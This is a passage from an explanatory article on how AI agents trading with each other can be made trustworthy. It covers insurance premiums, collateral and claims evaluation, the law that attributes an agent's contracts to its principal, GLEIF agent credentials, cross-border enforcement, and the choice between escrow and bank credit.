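For example, suppose a user wants to pay an agent a $2 fee to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee can stay in escrow until the exchange is complete, but the $10 can't, because the agent needs it to make the exchange. An underwriter offers to insure the $10 for 20 cents if the agent posts $1 of collateral. If the agent refuses, the user can cancel or go ahead uninsured.

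When the user's own assistant arranges the deal, the assistant and either the user or the underwriter must approve the release of the $10. Only the user can pay for the insurance.

The premium is

*p*(*M* − *D*)(1 + λ),

where *p* is the estimated probability of failure, *M* the money at risk, *D* the agent's collateral and λ the underwriter's markup. The underwriter asks for little collateral when it thinks a job is safe and nearly the full amount when it thinks a job is risky.

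In a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, buyers took the insurance if they thought it was worth more than it cost. Sellers became less willing to post collateral as the required share rose. With no markup, buyers chose insurance for 44.6% of jobs, and their average losses from failed jobs fell by 61%. With a 100% markup, they chose it for 12.6% of jobs, and those losses fell by 24%.

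The losses don't include the premiums that buyers paid, so the 61% overstates buyers' gain. Much of the benefit came from replacing occasional large losses with small regular payments. The collateral also helped by preventing some risky jobs.

Without a markup, the underwriter finished with a balance of −$1,412, even though it knew every failure rate exactly. A premium with no markup only breaks even on average, so bad luck will sometimes cause a loss. With a 10% markup, the underwriter finished with $3,419. It did worst when it failed to recognise any of the risks. Its prices were then so low that buyers wanted insurance for 82% of jobs, and it finished $67,483 in debt. Customers therefore need to know about an underwriter's reserves, because its popularity is no evidence that it can pay.

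### A premium for the image order

The image order would normally need only escrow, because the seller can do the work before it receives the $4,000. But suppose the seller can't afford the $2,500 of work and asks for the full price in advance. If one such order in ten fails completely and the underwriter's markup is 20%, the premium depends on the seller's collateral as follows:

| Seller's collateral | Premium | Seller's gain from taking the money and delivering nothing |
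|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $4,000 |
| $1,000 | $360 | $3,000 |
| $2,500 | $180 | $1,500 |
| $4,000 | $0 | $0 |

The buyer's expected loss without insurance is $400. With no collateral, insurance would cost $480, which makes sense only if the buyer can't afford to lose the whole $4,000 at once. With $1,000 of collateral, the premium falls to $360, which is less than the expected loss.

But that bargain depends on the failure rate staying at 10%. An honest seller makes $1,500, while a seller with no reputation to protect can make $3,000 by cheating and forfeiting $1,000 of collateral. If all such sellers cheated, the underwriter would collect $360 and pay out $3,000 on every order. Honesty is more profitable for these sellers only if the collateral exceeds $2,500, the cost of doing the work.

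A seller that can't afford $2,500 of work probably can't post $2,500 of collateral either. Many construction firms solve the same problem with a performance bond. A surety company promises to compensate the customer if the builder fails to finish, and the builder promises to repay the surety. The surety therefore examines the builder's finances before it signs, much as the Hamburg bank examines the importer's. An image seller with a business history could buy a bond without locking up cash, but an anonymous seller would have little to show the surety.

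### Who decides that a covered failure occurred

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, an evaluator decides whether the job failed and whether the policy covers the failure. The simulation skipped this step by assuming that everyone learned the true result. An underwriter can estimate the failure rate perfectly and still lose money if the evaluator makes mistakes, although *Quantifying Trust* calls estimating risk the main bottleneck.

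Suppose that buyers claim whenever they can, and the evaluator wrongly upholds claims on 5% of good image orders. If 10% of orders fail, the underwriter pays on 14.5% of orders. If the seller's collateral is $1,000, the expected payout is $435, more than the $360 premium. Some honest sellers also lose their collateral. If the underwriter chose the evaluator, the evaluator might well reject valid claims instead, and buyers would pay for insurance that seldom paid out.

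Both problems are smaller when the policy covers only events that a program can check. An insurer can easily cover the risk that no files arrive by 15 January, or that fewer than 10,000 images arrive. AI judges would have to decide claims about unprofessional-looking pictures, so insurance against such pictures has all the weaknesses of those judges. A buyer may do better to insure against non-delivery and accept the risk of ugly pictures.

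### Who an agent's contract binds

Fisher and McCormack (2026) point out in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that an AI agent has no legal existence of its own. It therefore can't owe anyone money, and in most cases its contract binds the person or firm that uses it.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If the seller's agent promises 10,000 images by 15 January, the seller can't avoid the contract just because nobody in its office read the order.

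UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It lets the two parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, each action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. An optional rule prevents a party from relying on an action that it knew, or should have known, the system's user could not reasonably have expected. If the buyer's agent mistakenly added a zero and offered $40,000 for the images when the usual price was $4,000, the seller would probably have to give up the extra money. Like all model laws, this one has no force until a country enacts it.

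Courts may be less forgiving where no such rule applies. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. The majority judged whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. That test suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent that chooses its own tactics during a negotiation, long after its developer has finished work.

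The principal may want to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent. According to the review of legal opinion in GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), courts will probably look first at the agent's terms of service, which are likely to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. A buyer whose agent orders the wrong images may therefore have no claim against the seller or the agent's developer.

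### From a wallet address to a firm that can be sued

A rule that binds the principal doesn't help if nobody can find the principal. A signature from a wallet shows that someone controlled its key, but not who that person was. Fisher and McCormack, who run a blockchain company and the American Arbitration Association respectively, observe that whether the principal can be identified depends heavily on how the agent pays. A card or bank payment leads back to an institution that has checked its customer's identity, but a payment from a private cryptocurrency wallet may not lead to anyone identifiable.

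GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), wants to use that identifier to fill the gap. An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies a particular company or other organisation in a public database. A digital version, the vLEI, can also prove that a named person holds a particular role there. The foundation proposes adding a credential for agents, which would work like this for an image buyer:

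1. The buyer's company has an LEI, and its finance director has a vLEI credential showing her role.
2. She issues the agent a credential to buy images for up to $5,000 per order until the end of January.
3. The agent presents the whole chain of credentials with its order.
4. The seller or its payment provider checks that each credential is genuine, that nobody has revoked it, and that the order is within the limits.

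The seller then knows which company it can sue, and the company can't easily deny having authorised the purchase. The buyer could use the same chain to find out who stands behind the seller's agent.

The agent credential is still a proposal. GLEIF hasn't settled its exact format or decided whether an agent can pass its authority on to other agents. Payment providers have no standard way to check the credential, and it doesn't prove that the agent is still running the software its owner authorised.

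An identifier also doesn't show that a company has any money. A fraudster can register a shell company with no assets, obtain an LEI for it and sign every order correctly, though this is slower and more expensive than creating a new wallet. A buyer still needs the company's accounts, a bond or a bank's promise to know whether suing it would be worthwhile.

### Where cross-border enforcement fails

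A buyer that knows the seller's name can still fail to recover its money. The order may not specify whose law applies or which court can hear the case. The seller may ignore the proceedings. Even if the buyer wins, the courts where the seller keeps its assets may not enforce the judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to make judgments easier to enforce abroad, but it has relatively few members.

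Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. Agents could include an arbitration clause in every order at no cost. Each order should also name the parties, because a court can't enforce an award against a wallet address alone.

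For a $4,000 order, the expense of suing is often a bigger obstacle than the law. If the buyer has a 90% chance of winning and a 30% chance of then collecting, its claim is worth $1,080 before costs. Within the European Union, a simplified procedure handles most cross-border claims of up to €5,000, usually in writing and without lawyers, but there is no worldwide equivalent.

An insurer can make lawsuits practical by combining claims. If it has compensated 200 buyers cheated by the same company, it can take over their claims and sue for up to $800,000. That amount would justify hiring lawyers and tracing assets, and the threat of such a suit might deter a seller that wouldn't fear one from any single buyer. This works only if the insurer can link the 200 orders to one company, so it has good reason to offer lower premiums when a seller has a verified Legal Entity Identifier (LEI).

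### Bank credit or locked cash

A seller's agent can confirm that the $4,000 is in escrow without knowing anything about the buyer, its bank or its country's courts. A bank's promise to pay is useful only if the agent can judge the bank's reliability, but it lets the buyer use its cash while the seller works.

For a single order of amount *A* that takes *T* years at an interest rate *r*, locking the price costs *ArT*. An issuer that promises to pay instead has to spend *F* on assessing the buyer, and expects to lose a fraction *d* of the amount because some buyers default. If it charges only enough to cover these costs, locking the money is cheaper when

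*ArT* < *F* + *Ad*.

Suppose the interest rate is 10%, an assessment costs $500 and one promise in a thousand ends in a total loss.

| Purchase | Cost of locking the price | Cost of an issuer's promise |
|---|---|---|
| One image order, two weeks | $15 | $504 |
| One coffee shipment, 60 days | $6,575 | $900 |
| Each of 1,000 image orders a year, with one assessment | $15 | $4.50 |

As before, locked cash suits a single image order and bank credit suits the coffee shipment. But a company that places 1,000 image orders a year would have about 38 open at any time, which would lock up more than $150,000. Bank credit suits that company better, because once a bank has assessed it, the bank could back all of its orders cheaply.

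The issuer could be a bank, a payment company or a marketplace that promises to pay sellers on behalf of buyers it knows, up to a limit for each buyer. If the issuer isn't a bank, sellers would need to check its capital and supervision, since a marketplace that guarantees $50 million of orders with $100,000 in reserve could fail after 25 defaults of $4,000. A seller's agent that can't make this check should ask for locked money.
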